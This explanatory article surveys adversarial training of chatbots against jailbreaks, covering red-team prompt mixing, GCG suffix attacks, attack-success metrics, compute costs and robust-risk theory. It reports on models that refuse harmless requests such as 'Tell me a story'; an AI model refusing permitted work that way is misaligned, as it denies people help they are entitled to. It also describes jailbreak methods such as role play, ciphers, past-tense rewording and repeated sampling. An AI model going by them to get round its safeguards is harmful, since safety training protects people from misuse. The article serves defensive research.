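# Adversarial training of language models with human-written red-team prompts

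## Adversarial training, refusals and jailbreaks

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models harder to fool. Developers attack their own model during training and teach it to respond correctly to the inputs the attack finds. The method was developed in image recognition, where a computer can find such inputs in a few steps. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots, the search took far too long, so Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, instead tried training on hostile prompts written by people.

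### How a model learns to answer and to refuse

A language model's first and longest training, on text from the web, teaches it only to predict how a passage continues. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a model at this stage that is asked for the capital of France. It may respond by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy, because more questions are a plausible continuation of the text.

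In instruction fine-tuning, developers collect instructions, pair each with a good reply, and train the model further on the pairs so that it responds to instructions. The model still learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), but the trainers score only its predictions of the reply, so it learns to write replies rather than imitate users. Instruction data sets have grown from about ten thousand examples in the early recipes to about a million.

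Language models usually get more training after the first round, and leading models now go through many further rounds. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes this process for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers first fine-tuned GPT-3 on replies written by hired labellers. They then collected people's rankings of the model's outputs and used reinforcement learning to make the kinds of output people preferred more likely.

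Developers can teach a model to refuse during fine-tuning, by adding harmful requests with a short apology as the target reply, or during preference training, by rewarding refusals over compliant answers. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, describe the result as a model that recognises a request as harmful and declines it. This training does not necessarily remove what the model learned from the web, so Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, distinguish attacks on chatbots from attacks on image classifiers. Someone attacking a classifier wants it to make a mistake, while someone attacking a chatbot wants to use a capability that it already has but normally withholds.

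Wei and colleagues also define a jailbreak. An attacker takes a request P that developers have trained the model to refuse and submits a modified prompt P′. The attack succeeds if the model gives an on-topic answer to P. In one of their milder examples, P asks what tools are needed to cut down a stop sign. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 both refused when asked directly, but both answered modified prompts, such as ones that put the request inside a role play, set conditions on how the reply must begin, or used an unusual encoding.

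"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" proposes two reasons why jailbreaks work. The first is competing objectives. A model has learned both to follow instructions and to refuse, and a prompt can make these objectives conflict. The second is mismatched generalisation. The web text a model is trained on covers far more than its safety training does, so the model may understand a request in a form that no refusal example took. Attacks built on these two ideas succeeded on all 32 requests in a set drawn from the developers' own red-teaming, and on over 96% of the prompts tested overall. The models tested date from early 2023, but the result shows that refusing a plain request is little assurance that a model will refuse the same request in disguise.

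### Adversarial training in image classification

The best-known adversarial example is a picture of a panda. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, reproduce it in their review: after a change to the pixels too slight to notice, a classifier labels the panda a gibbon. The attacker finds the change by calculus. A classifier in training has a loss, a number that is large when its answer is wrong, and the gradient of the loss shows which way to nudge each pixel to make that number grow. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step in that direction:

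$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here x is the image, y is its correct label, θ is the model's parameters, L is the loss, and ε is the small amount by which each pixel's value may change.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, included adversarial images in training. Random noise of the same maximum size was a poor substitute, and networks trained on it still misclassified 86% to 90% of adversarial images. Adversarial training works better because it searches for changes that cause errors, whereas random changes seldom point in a harmful direction, so a network learns little from them.

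The procedure that developed from this work is a loop. At each training step the developer takes a batch of images, attacks the model in its current state, puts the altered images into the batch with their correct labels, and updates the parameters. At the next step the attack starts again, against the updated model. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote down what the loop is trying to achieve. For a training set of n images, their objective becomes:

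$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\delta_i \in S}\ L(\theta, x_i+\delta_i, y_i)$$

The set S contains every change the attacker may make to an image, for instance all those that alter no pixel's value by more than ε, and δᵢ is the change the attacker chooses for image xᵢ, whose correct label is yᵢ. In the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for the allowed change that raises the loss most. The sum, divided by n, averages the resulting losses over the training set. In the outer minimisation, the trainer picks parameters that keep this average worst-case loss as small as possible.

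If a model brought the quantity close to zero, no change in S could make it err. This guarantee covers only changes in S, and it assumes that the inner search finds something near the worst case. Mądry and colleagues ran that search by repeating the gradient step many times and moving the image back into S whenever a step took it outside. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their best networks classified 89% of handwritten digits correctly but only 46% of small colour photographs. Adversarial training therefore gives only partial protection even in image classification, the field where it began. Jain and colleagues add that it protects against a narrow class of attacks and generally reduces ordinary performance somewhat.

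An attack on an image has to stay close to the original, but Mazeika and colleagues point out that an attack on a chatbot can be any input. Adversarial training of a chatbot also has a different purpose, which is to restrict what the model will produce rather than to smooth its response to small disturbances. The same formula can still be used if x is a harmful request and y is a refusal, but S then has to include every prompt that fits into the model's input.

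### Attacks that an algorithm finds

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, July 2023) introduced greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an attack on text that came close to playing the inner role. GCG leaves the harmful request unchanged and searches for a suffix that makes the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing. A model that has begun by agreeing tends to carry on and answer. The search combines gradients with random trials. It doesn't favour readable language, so the suffixes are usually gibberish made of scraps of words, code and punctuation.

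The researchers tuned one suffix on 25 harmful requests and tried it on 100 others. With the suffix, Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta, answered 84% of the new requests, and Vicuna-7B, another open chatbot, answered 98%. Suffixes tuned on open models also worked on commercial ones. Without a suffix, GPT-3.5 answered 1.8% of 388 harmful requests and GPT-4 answered 8.0%. When the researchers tried several suffixes on each request and counted it as answered if any of them worked, the figures rose to 86.6% and 46.9%, though Claude 2 answered only 2.1%. These systems are long out of date, but defenders in 2023 were responding to these results, and the attack was too slow to run inside a training loop.

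### Counting successes

All of these percentages are attack success rates (ASR). Mazeika and colleagues define the measure, in slightly simplified notation, as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f(x_i),\, y\big)$$

where the x's are N attack prompts, f(x) is the model's reply to a prompt, y is now the harmful behaviour that the attacker wants, and c is a judge that returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The difficulty is all in c.

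The cheapest way to judge whether an attack succeeded is to check the reply against a list of refusal phrases. Jain and colleagues used 29 strings, among them "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", and counted an attack as successful if the reply contained none of them. Lists like this are still in use. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses a list of thirty phrases as its primary measure for about 215,000 replies, because matching phrases is instant and free, and uses a language model as a second judge.

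Phrase matching errs in both directions. A reply that rambles, misses the point or makes a joke contains no refusal phrase, so it scores as a success. For this reason, Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, calls the method a weak proxy for compliance. A reply that complies in full but warns that the act is "illegal" scores as a refusal, because the 2023 list includes that word, along with "Hello!" and "OpenAI". Length also matters, because a longer reply has more room for a listed phrase. Mazeika and colleagues found that the number of tokens generated could shift the ASR by up to 30%.

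The usual alternative is a trained classifier, a second language model that decides whether the reply is an instance of the harmful behaviour. The HarmBench classifier agreed with human labels on 93% of a validation set, compared with 70% for phrase matching. Mu tested it on 400 labelled replies from another source and found it 88.3% accurate. The HarmBench classifier requires a clear and substantial instance of the behaviour, but code that does not run still counts, because the aim is to measure what the model will attempt, not how well it does it.

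Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) compared the two judges in *What Counts as Attack Success?* They ran GCG against two Llama models, collected 1,040 replies, and had one researcher label every reply by hand. The researcher found 48 successes, an ASR of 4.6%. Phrase matching missed 7 of them and wrongly added 27, which gave an ASR of 6.5%. The HarmBench classifier missed 21 and wrongly added 6, which gave an ASR of 3.2%. Many of the classifier's misses were answers to requests for misinformation, where it is hard to say what is harmful. In one of the paper's illustrations, a model asked for fake news writes an obvious joke about a pizza-powered Tesla and notes that it is false, and phrase matching counts the reply as a successful attack.

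The labels come from one person, so they are a reference point rather than ground truth. Even so, a gap of a few points between two studies means little if they used different judges. Zou and colleagues reported an 84% success rate for GCG on Llama 2, while Wan and colleagues counted 4.2% by hand. A difference in judges could not account for a gap that large, so how researchers set up and run the attack must also matter a great deal.

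### What the attacker has to work with

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients through them, as GCG requires. A black-box attacker, such as a person using a public chatbot, can only send prompts and see the output, which may include token probabilities but is often just text. In a transfer attack, the attacker finds a prompt that works on another model and then uses it on the target, so preparing the attack requires no access to the target. Zou and colleagues did this with prompts they found using Vicuna and then used on GPT-4.

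White-box robustness may be an unrealistic goal for chatbots. Jain and colleagues observe that anyone with a model's parameters can fine-tune away its refusals without needing clever prompts. They suggest that defenders focus first on attackers who lack access to the parameters and other key parts of the defence.

Whether an attack is adaptive is a separate question from how much access the attacker has. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defence is complete, using knowledge of it. A static test instead uses a fixed set of prompts that worked on earlier models, such as old GCG suffixes replayed against a newly trained model. Running the GCG search again on the new model is a harder test, but Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*,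 would not call it adaptive unless the attacker had also adjusted the search to the defence.

Research on image recognition drew the same distinction between static and adaptive attacks earlier. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen published defences and got past all of them, although the defences' inventors had already attempted adaptive evaluations. Static prompts are a much easier test than those evaluations.

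### The substitute

Red-team prompt mixing trains a model to refuse harmful prompts written by human red-teamers. During instruction fine-tuning, developers draw a set share β of the training samples (the mixing rate) from these prompts, each paired with a refusal, and the rest from ordinary instructions. Jain and colleagues proposed the method in a 2023 paper as an approximation to adversarial training. It keeps the outer minimization of the min-max objective but omits the inner search for prompts that maximize the loss.

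## Why human-written prompts replaced generated attacks

Jain and colleagues said they left out the inner search because it required too much computation and it was unclear which training examples to attack. Human-written prompts also had advantages in 2023 that the paper does not give as reasons. A large collection was already public, and prompts written by people look more like what users type than GCG's gibberish does.

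### The cost of a fresh attack

Jain and colleagues note that one gradient step can be enough to attack an image, and that even strong adversarial training schemes use fewer than ten for each training step. Text has no equivalent of a small change to a pixel, because the attacker can only swap tokens in the suffix for others from a fixed vocabulary. LLaMA, the Meta model used in the 2023 experiment, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which allows about 10⁹⁰ different suffixes of 20 tokens.

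GCG therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist promising swaps. At each step it draws 512 candidate suffixes, runs the model on all of them and keeps the best. Nasr and colleagues point out that the default search repeats this for 500 steps to produce one 20-token suffix. Adding one run per step to compute the gradient brings the total to 256,500 runs of the model. The search in the 2023 paper took twice as many, 513,000, because it worked against two models at once. Jain and colleagues estimate that such attacks take five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on images.

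Mazeika and colleagues report that one GCG attack on a model with 7 billion parameters takes 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre GPU. We can use that figure to estimate how much GPU time full adversarial training would have needed in the 2023 experiment by Jain and colleagues. The ordinary instructions in that experiment came from Alpaca, a set of about 52,000 instructions and replies. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023, *Alpaca*) had an OpenAI model generate the set from 175 human-written examples. Jain and colleagues trained for three epochs (passes through the data) with a mixing rate β of 0.2.

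| Quantity | Working | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Samples drawn in three epochs | 52,000 × 3 | 156,000 |
| Harmful prompts among them | 156,000 × 0.2 | 31,200 |
| A fresh GCG attack on each | 31,200 × 20 minutes | 10,400 GPU-hours |
| The fine-tuning itself | 4 GPUs × 12 hours | 48 GPU-hours |

Generating the attacks would have taken more than 200 times as long as the training itself. A batch of 128 samples contains about 26 harmful prompts, and generating attacks for them would have taken about 8.5 GPU-hours, while each model update normally takes two to three GPU-minutes. On four GPUs, the whole run would have lasted about 108 days instead of half a day.

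The 48 GPU-hours come from RTX A5000s, which are smaller than the A100, so the comparison understates how much more compute the attacks need than the training. A fairer comparison is with Taori and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model of the same size on eight A100s in three hours, or 24 GPU-hours, for less than $100. The attacks take about 430 times as many GPU-hours as that training, and at the same hourly price they would cost up to $43,000.

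The estimate depends most heavily on the assumption that the trainer never reuses an attack. Strict adversarial training requires this because the model changes with every update, and an old attack may no longer be close to the worst case. Relaxing the requirement could avoid nearly all the searches. Zou and colleagues had already shown that one suffix can work on many requests, so a single search could supply a suffix for all 31,200 prompts, but the model might then learn little beyond refusing that suffix.

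The other assumptions matter less, because changing them would not have brought the compute anywhere near 48 GPU-hours. The table treats β as a share of a fixed number of samples. If the harmful prompts were added to the full Alpaca set instead, there would be 39,000 of them and the attacks would take 13,000 GPU-hours. The table also assumes that each search runs for its full 20 minutes. Early in training, when the model refuses little, a search that stopped at its first success would finish sooner. Later, a 20-minute search may fail, because a model that has learned to resist GCG needs a longer one. Jain and colleagues wrote that a single attack string can take hours even on several GPUs.

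### The labelling problem

Faster computers would not have solved the problem of choosing which examples to attack. In image recognition, the trainer can attack any training picture and keep its label, because a panda with slightly altered pixels is still a panda. Instruction data consist mostly of harmless requests, such as summarizing an article. As Jain and colleagues point out, a model should not refuse such requests with or without a jailbreak attached, so there is no refusal for a jailbreak to bypass.

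A trainer could still apply the min-max formula literally, by searching for a suffix that spoils the summary and training the model to write a good summary anyway. The model might learn to ignore stray text, but it would not learn to refuse anything, because no example would contain a refusal. Changing the label to a refusal would be worse, because the model would learn to refuse requests for summaries whenever they contain something odd.

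An attack on a chatbot aims at a particular harmful reply, so *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) uses training examples with three parts: a harmful request, the harmful reply an attacker wants, and the safe reply the trainer wants. Ordinary instruction data lack such examples. Adversarial training for refusals therefore has to start from a collection of harmful requests, whether people write them or a program generates them.

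A collection of harmful requests is not enough by itself, however. The objective of red-team prompt mixing shows why:

$$\min_{\theta}\ (1-\beta)\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]\;+\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim H}\big[L(\theta,x,r)\big]$$

D is the set of ordinary instructions x with their replies y, H is the set of red-team prompts, r is a refusal, and 𝔼 is the average over samples. If β is 1, only the second term remains, and the target is always r. A model can then bring the loss close to zero by refusing every prompt, since nothing in the data penalises it for refusing harmless requests. Jain and colleagues report that training on harmful prompts alone quickly produces a model that does this. The first term prevents it by increasing the loss each time the model refuses an ordinary instruction.

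Full adversarial training would have the same two terms but add an inner search for attacks to the second. The labelling problem explains why the method needs both harmful prompts and ordinary instructions. The method leaves the harmful prompts unattacked only because the inner search takes so much compute.

A model can still over-refuse when its training includes ordinary instructions. Xhonneux and colleagues examined a model that Mazeika and colleagues had trained on GCG attacks mixed with ordinary conversations. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered when the user asked politely whether it could tell one. Polite phrasing also got it to answer a harmful request that it otherwise refused. The harmful requests in its training were mostly blunt commands, and the model had apparently learned to identify harm by grammar. If the harmful and harmless examples differ in style, a model can separate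 them by style and still score well on both terms.

Xhonneux and colleagues also trained models with a loss that discourages the new model from drifting too far from the original. This version still needed the harmful requests, but it didn't need ordinary instructions to keep the model from refusing everything.

### A collection that already existed

Jain and colleagues took their harmful prompts from a large dataset that the AI company Anthropic had gathered by red-teaming and described in 2022. Few university researchers could have built such a dataset. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) notes that large-scale human red-teaming is rare outside industry because of its cost.

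Human-written prompts were cheap in 2023 because someone else had already paid for them. If a writer needs ten minutes per prompt, writing 31,200 new ones would take 5,200 hours, or more than two years of full-time work, and a developer who wanted prompts aimed at each new version of a model would have to pay again every time. Mazeika and colleagues' main complaint about manual red-teaming is that it scales poorly. The fair comparison is between reusing old human prompts and generating new attacks, and much of the saving comes from the reuse.

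### Realism and its limits

One argument for human-written prompts is that a developer should train against what people actually send. Most people who want a harmful answer type sentences into a chat window, and few run a gradient search to generate an attack. If a model can learn from only a limited number of harmful examples, readable ones should prevent more harm in ordinary use than strings of punctuation and code.

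Another argument for human-written prompts is that simpler defences can catch gibberish, so a developer could leave it to a filter and use training for the readable prompts that pass. Perplexity measures how improbable a piece of text is under a language model, and GCG suffixes score very high on it. Jain and colleagues set a filter at the highest perplexity found among a standard set of plain harmful requests, and it stopped nearly every GCG attack on five models. When they made the search favour fluent text as well, the attack soon became no more successful than the plain request. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) reports that requiring fluency also lowers the attack success rate with a much simpler filter, based on how often short sequences of tokens occur.

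But the filter also flagged an average of 6% to 9% of ordinary instructions across the five models, depending on the version, which Jain and colleagues consider too many to discard. Shorter suffixes also did better against it. With a 10-token suffix and some weight on fluency, the attack succeeded 52% of the time, and 32% of the attacks passed a filter that checks the text in short windows.

So far, skilled people are also better than algorithms at attacking language models. Nasr and colleagues wrote in 2025 that automated attacks were still slow, expensive and hard to tune, and that expert humans routinely outperformed them. In image recognition, by contrast, a few lines of code attack a model better than any person can. The experts' success gives developers a good reason to study human attacks, but a weaker reason to rely on a fixed collection of them, because experts succeed by trying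 things and adjusting to what the model does.

Expert attackers don't always write readable prompts either. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) assembled 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers attacking deployed safeguards. Nineteen used ciphers to disguise the model's input and output. The other nine used techniques such as role play, prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the model reads) and adversarial suffixes. The jailbreaks were chosen for breadth, so these counts are weak evidence of how common each technique is.

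The main objection to the argument from realism is that an attacker can still run the optimiser. A defender who wants fresh attacks has to pay for tens of thousands of them, while an attacker needs only one that works. At the A100 price that Taori and colleagues paid, 20 minutes of GCG costs less than $1.50. The attacker can then post the result for others to copy, so an attack that is rare in a developer's logs today may be common next week.

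Jain and colleagues propose limiting an attacker's computing budget, as research on images limits the size of a change to the pixels. A defence is then worth having if it makes attacks require much more computation. Nasr and colleagues set a stricter standard, arguing that a defence that a cluster of GPUs can break in 24 hours does not provide real security. The disagreement is partly about purpose. Realism is a sensible guide for a developer who wants to reduce harmful answers across millions of ordinary conversations, but it offers no protection against a determined attacker, who will choose whatever the training left out.

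### What changed when attacks became cheaper

The argument that generated attacks required too much computation weakened within months. By early 2024, Mazeika and colleagues had trained a 7-billion-parameter model against GCG in 128 GPU-hours with R2D2, a method that keeps a pool of attacks and updates a few at a time. Embedding-space adversarial training reduced the computation further by altering the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, which, unlike words, can be changed by small amounts. Xhonneux and colleagues count 20 passes through the model for one such attack, compared with 2,570 for the brief GCG update that R2D2 uses. At 20 passes each, the 31,200 attacks in the worked example would need about 624,000 passes, while full GCG searches would need about eight billion.

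Even attacks that need relatively little computation add noticeably to the total for training. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, estimate that an eight-step attack on a model's internal representations accounts for about two-thirds of the computation in training, roughly tripling the total. In their tests on an 8-billion-parameter model, a training step with R2D2 took about 20 times as much computation as one with embedding-space attacks. They trained classifiers, not chatbots, so the ratio may differ for a model that writes long replies.

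A ready-made collection also became less of an advantage because language models can now rewrite harmful requests. *MixAT* (2025) trains on machine-written paraphrases that use persuasion to disguise the request, chosen because they are cheap to generate, strong and varied. Adding GCG attacks made training eight times as expensive for a small gain in robustness. The paraphrases also weaken part of the argument from realism, since developers no longer need people to write every readable attack.

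The labelling problem remains. R2D2, embedding-space training and *MixAT* all start with harmful requests paired with safe replies, and all need some way to keep the model from refusing everything else. But they avoid the 2023 compromise of training on those requests exactly as someone wrote them.

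## What theory says a fixed set of prompts leaves out

The red-team prompt mixing objective differs from the min-max objective in three ways. It has no inner maximisation, it takes harmful prompts from a fixed set H that does not depend on the current model, and its target for those prompts is a refusal r instead of the original answer.

### What each change removes

The inner maximisation ties the training loss L to the worst case. For a red-team prompt x, let S(x) be all the prompts an attacker could send to get the same harmful answer, including x itself. Then

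$$L(\theta,x,r)\ \le\ \max_{x'\in S(x)} L(\theta,x',r)$$

Mixing minimises the left side, while an attacker exploits the right. The left side is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so it can be close to zero while some rewording of x still works. Minimising an upper bound would limit the worst-case loss, which can't exceed that bound. Mądry and colleagues wrote that the first step towards a guarantee is to define precisely which attacks a model should resist. Mixing has no such definition, so even perfect training would guarantee only that the model refuses the exact prompts in H.

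A trainer could use prompts that do not depend on the current model without giving up search, by searching once against another model and reusing the results. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) tested something close to this with image classifiers, alternating between attacks on the model in training and attacks computed beforehand on other, fixed models. The classifiers became much more resistant to attacks transferred from models that had played no part in the training, but they were more vulnerable than ordinary adversarially trained classifiers to single-step attacks aimed directly at them. By analogy, mixing in such prompts should help more against attacks borrowed from other models than against attacks tailored to the current one. The analogy is loose, though, because the image classifiers were still trained partly on attacks against themselves.

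The third change gives every harmful prompt the same kind of target. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, write out the loss that Mazeika and colleagues used for generated attacks. It rewards the refusal and also penalises the harmful reply h that the attacker wants:

$$-\log p_\theta(r\mid x')\;-\;\log\big(1-p_\theta(h\mid x')\big)$$

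Basic mixing keeps only the first term. Jain and colleagues also tried a version with an ascent step, which trains the model away from the harmful reply recorded in the red-team data. That step raises −log p(h | x), which has no upper bound, so making the reply less likely always improves the objective. The second term above, by contrast, levels off once the harmful reply is improbable.

Jain and colleagues used one fixed refusal, which may also make refusing easier to remove. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, argues that if every refusal starts with the same token, training pushes the model's internal activations in nearly the same direction each time. The paper measures the variety of openings by a quantity called stable rank, which for the first tokens works out as

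$$\mathrm{sr}=\frac{1}{\max_k f_k}$$

where fₖ is the share of refusals that begin with token k. A single opening gives 1, and ten equally common openings give 10. In a model with 1 billion parameters, more varied openings went with refusals that were harder to disable by deleting one direction from the activations. An attacker needs the model's parameters to do that, so the result has little bearing on people who can only send prompts.

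### Two sources of robust error

A model trained to resist attacks can fail because its training prompts covered natural language poorly, or because the trainer did not find the worst case near each prompt. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) separate these two errors in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*. The robust loss of a prompt is the highest loss within a small neighbourhood of it. The average robust loss over a training set is the empirical robust risk, and the average over the true distribution of prompts is the population robust risk, which a developer would like to reduce.

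Their criticism is of embedding-space adversarial training, which searches the neighbourhood of each prompt but starts from a small, fixed set of prompts. Red-team prompt mixing has the opposite weakness. If q̃ is the distribution of natural prompts that go with harmful replies, and ℓ is the robust loss with refusal as the target, we can split the gap between the population risk and the loss that mixing minimises:

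$$R_{\text{pop}}-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim H}\big[L(\theta,x,r)\big]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tilde q}\big[\ell(x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim H}\big[\ell(x)\big]}_{\text{coverage}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim H}\big[\ell(x)-L(\theta,x,r)\big]}_{\text{local worst case}}$$

Human-written prompts can reduce the coverage part, because more writers, topics and styles bring H closer to what people might send. The coverage part can even be negative if red-teamers write harder prompts than most people would, so the value of a low training loss depends on how hard the prompts in H are.

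The local part is never negative, and collecting more prompts does not directly reduce it. It shrinks only if the model happens to respond to a prompt's neighbours as it does to the prompt itself. When Hu and colleagues trained a model on varied natural prompts without any local search, it remained vulnerable to GCG and to randomly scrambled text.

In the same paper, Hu and colleagues define two kinds of attack that roughly match the two errors. A natural-language attack, which they call data-specific, is a prompt with high probability under q̃. Such a prompt tends to draw harmful replies from many models, because they learn from much of the same text. A model-specific attack has low probability under q̃ but high probability under the corresponding distribution for a particular model, and it generally fails on others. They put GCG in this group. Red-teamers mostly write in ordinary language,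 so mixing should work better against natural-language attacks than against model-specific ones.

The division has exceptions. Zou and colleagues found gibberish suffixes that also worked on commercial models, so a prompt can be very improbable as natural language and still transfer between models.

### The fidelity bound and its limits

To improve coverage, Hu and colleagues replace the fixed set of prompts with a diffusion language model, a kind of text generator that can fill in any missing part of a passage. Given a harmful reply, it can write prompts that might have led to it. Their theorem bounds the error from using this generator in place of natural language:

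$$\big|R_{\text{pop}}(\theta)-R_{\text{diff}}(\theta)\big|\ \le\ 2M\varepsilon$$

R_diff is the robust risk averaged over the generator's prompts. The theorem assumes that the robust loss always lies between −M and M, which a trainer can enforce by clipping it. It also assumes that the total variation distance between the generator's prompts and natural ones, averaged over harmful replies, is at most ε. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of outcomes. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

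The proof compares the average loss on a fixed harmful reply under the two distributions of prompts. The distributions differ in at most a share ε of their probability, and the loss on any two prompts differs by at most 2M, so the two averages differ by at most 2Mε. Averaging over replies gives the same bound for the risks. For example, if the loss lies between −10 and 10 and ε is 0.05, the two risks differ by at most 1.

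Hu and colleagues never measure ε, so nobody knows how tight the bound is for their generator. The theorem also concerns an average over everything the generator might write, whereas the main experiments used 1,600 prompts that the researchers had filtered for effectiveness. Finally, the bound limits only the difference between two risks, so both could still be high.

The bound is uninformative for a fixed set of human prompts. All of the set's probability is on the exact strings it contains, which have almost no probability in natural language, so the total variation distance between the two distributions is close to 1. The bound is then about 2M, but any two averages between −M and M differ by at most 2M anyway. Fixed sets may still be useful, because a model that has learned to refuse a prompt may well refuse a close paraphrase, even though total variation counts the two as entirely different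 outcomes.

### Average failure and worst-case failure

Even a small population risk would not stop a persistent attacker, because it is an average and the attacker needs only one success. Suppose a model answers a harmful request in 0.1% of the ways a person might phrase it. If p is that share and the attacker tries K phrasings independently, the chance that at least one works is

$$1-(1-p)^K = 1-0.999^{1000}\approx 63\%$$

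for 1,000 phrasings. The table also shows the effect of a defence that cuts the failure rate to a tenth.

| Phrasings tried | Chance of success if 0.1% fail | Chance of success if 0.01% fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 63.2% |

With the better defence, an attacker has to try ten times as many phrasings. That may stop someone typing by hand, but a script can try the extra phrasings. Testing can also miss the problem, because at a failure rate of 0.1%, a developer who tries 100 phrasings has about a 90% chance of finding no failures.

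Nguyen, Menon and colleagues give the same formula for repeated attempts in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), but caution that it may not describe adaptive attacks or requests that differ in difficulty. Someone who learns from each refusal should succeed more often than the formula implies, while someone who sends a thousand variations on a trick the model already refuses should succeed less often.

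Two very different models could also produce the same 0.1%. One always answers a few phrasings and never answers the rest, so the attacker has to keep rewording. The other answers any phrasing once in a thousand tries, so the attacker can keep resending the same prompt.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a separate model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests. The paraphrases often changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer from the tested model by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the worst paraphrase.

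Repeating a request word for word also worked. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely response, it complied with 1.6% of 313 plain harmful requests. When Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests got at least one answer that their judge scored as harmful. Part of that rise could be judging error, because the formula also applies to a judge's mistakes. With 10,000 answers per request, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would mark 63% of requests as answered even if the model never complied. Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test on Llama 2 with 100 answers per request. Phrase matching counted all 50 requests as successes, while a language-model judge counted half.

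When phrasings differ in their chances, the formula becomes what Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call aggregate risk:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

If 999 phrasings of a request never draw a harmful answer and one does half the time, the average probability is 0.05%, but the chance that at least one of them does when each is tried once is 50%. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probability among the prompts grows predictably as the number of prompts increases. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. The method assumes that later prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones, so its forecasts don't account for attackers who change technique.

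### Whether refusal generalises to the concept of harm

The strongest argument for mixing red-team prompts into training is that a model generalizes beyond the prompts it is trained to refuse. After pretraining, it can already distinguish many harmful requests from harmless ones. Fine-tuning might only have to teach it to refuse the requests it can already identify as harmful. A modest set of prompts could then protect against requests that no red-teamer wrote, including some disguised ones.

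*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) provides some support for this. It tested a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on harmful and harmless prompts with and without alarming words. The model refused all the harmful prompts, with or without alarming words, so it was not relying on the words alone. But it also refused 59% of the harmless prompts that contained alarming words. Because the model refused every harmful prompt, the test could have missed a modest effect of wording on those prompts.

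The first argument against relying on a fixed set of prompts is the mismatched generalisation that Wei and colleagues described, in which a model understands a request in a form that its safety training never covered. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) give a very simple example in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*. Rewording harmful requests in the past tense raised the attack success rate against GPT-4o from 1% to 88%, with up to 20 rewordings of each request. Some of that increase comes from the extra attempts. If every attempt had been independent and equally likely to succeed, 88% after 20 attempts would mean about 10% per attempt, still ten times the rate for direct requests.

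The judge scored the answers to past-tense requests as harmful, even though a question about the past may often be more innocent. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also showed that GPT-3.5 Turbo could learn to refuse past-tense requests when the fine-tuning data included them. This looks like a coverage error, since adding the missing form closed the gap. A defender who relies on such repairs has to find each form before attackers do.

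To generalise, the model also has to recognise harm in an unfamiliar form and then refuse because of it. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for these two steps inside Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They compared average activations on different sets of prompts to identify one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. Jailbreaks that gave the model a persona suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal in place, while disguising the request as code suppressed both. Once the model was writing its harmful reply, the harmfulness signal was strong under the persona attack and had returned more weakly under the code attack.

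If this is right, teaching a model to recognise more harmful requests would not stop a persona attack, because the model already recognises that the request is harmful. But the two signals do not explain everything, since the model answered requests rewritten by another language model even though they activated the refusal direction.

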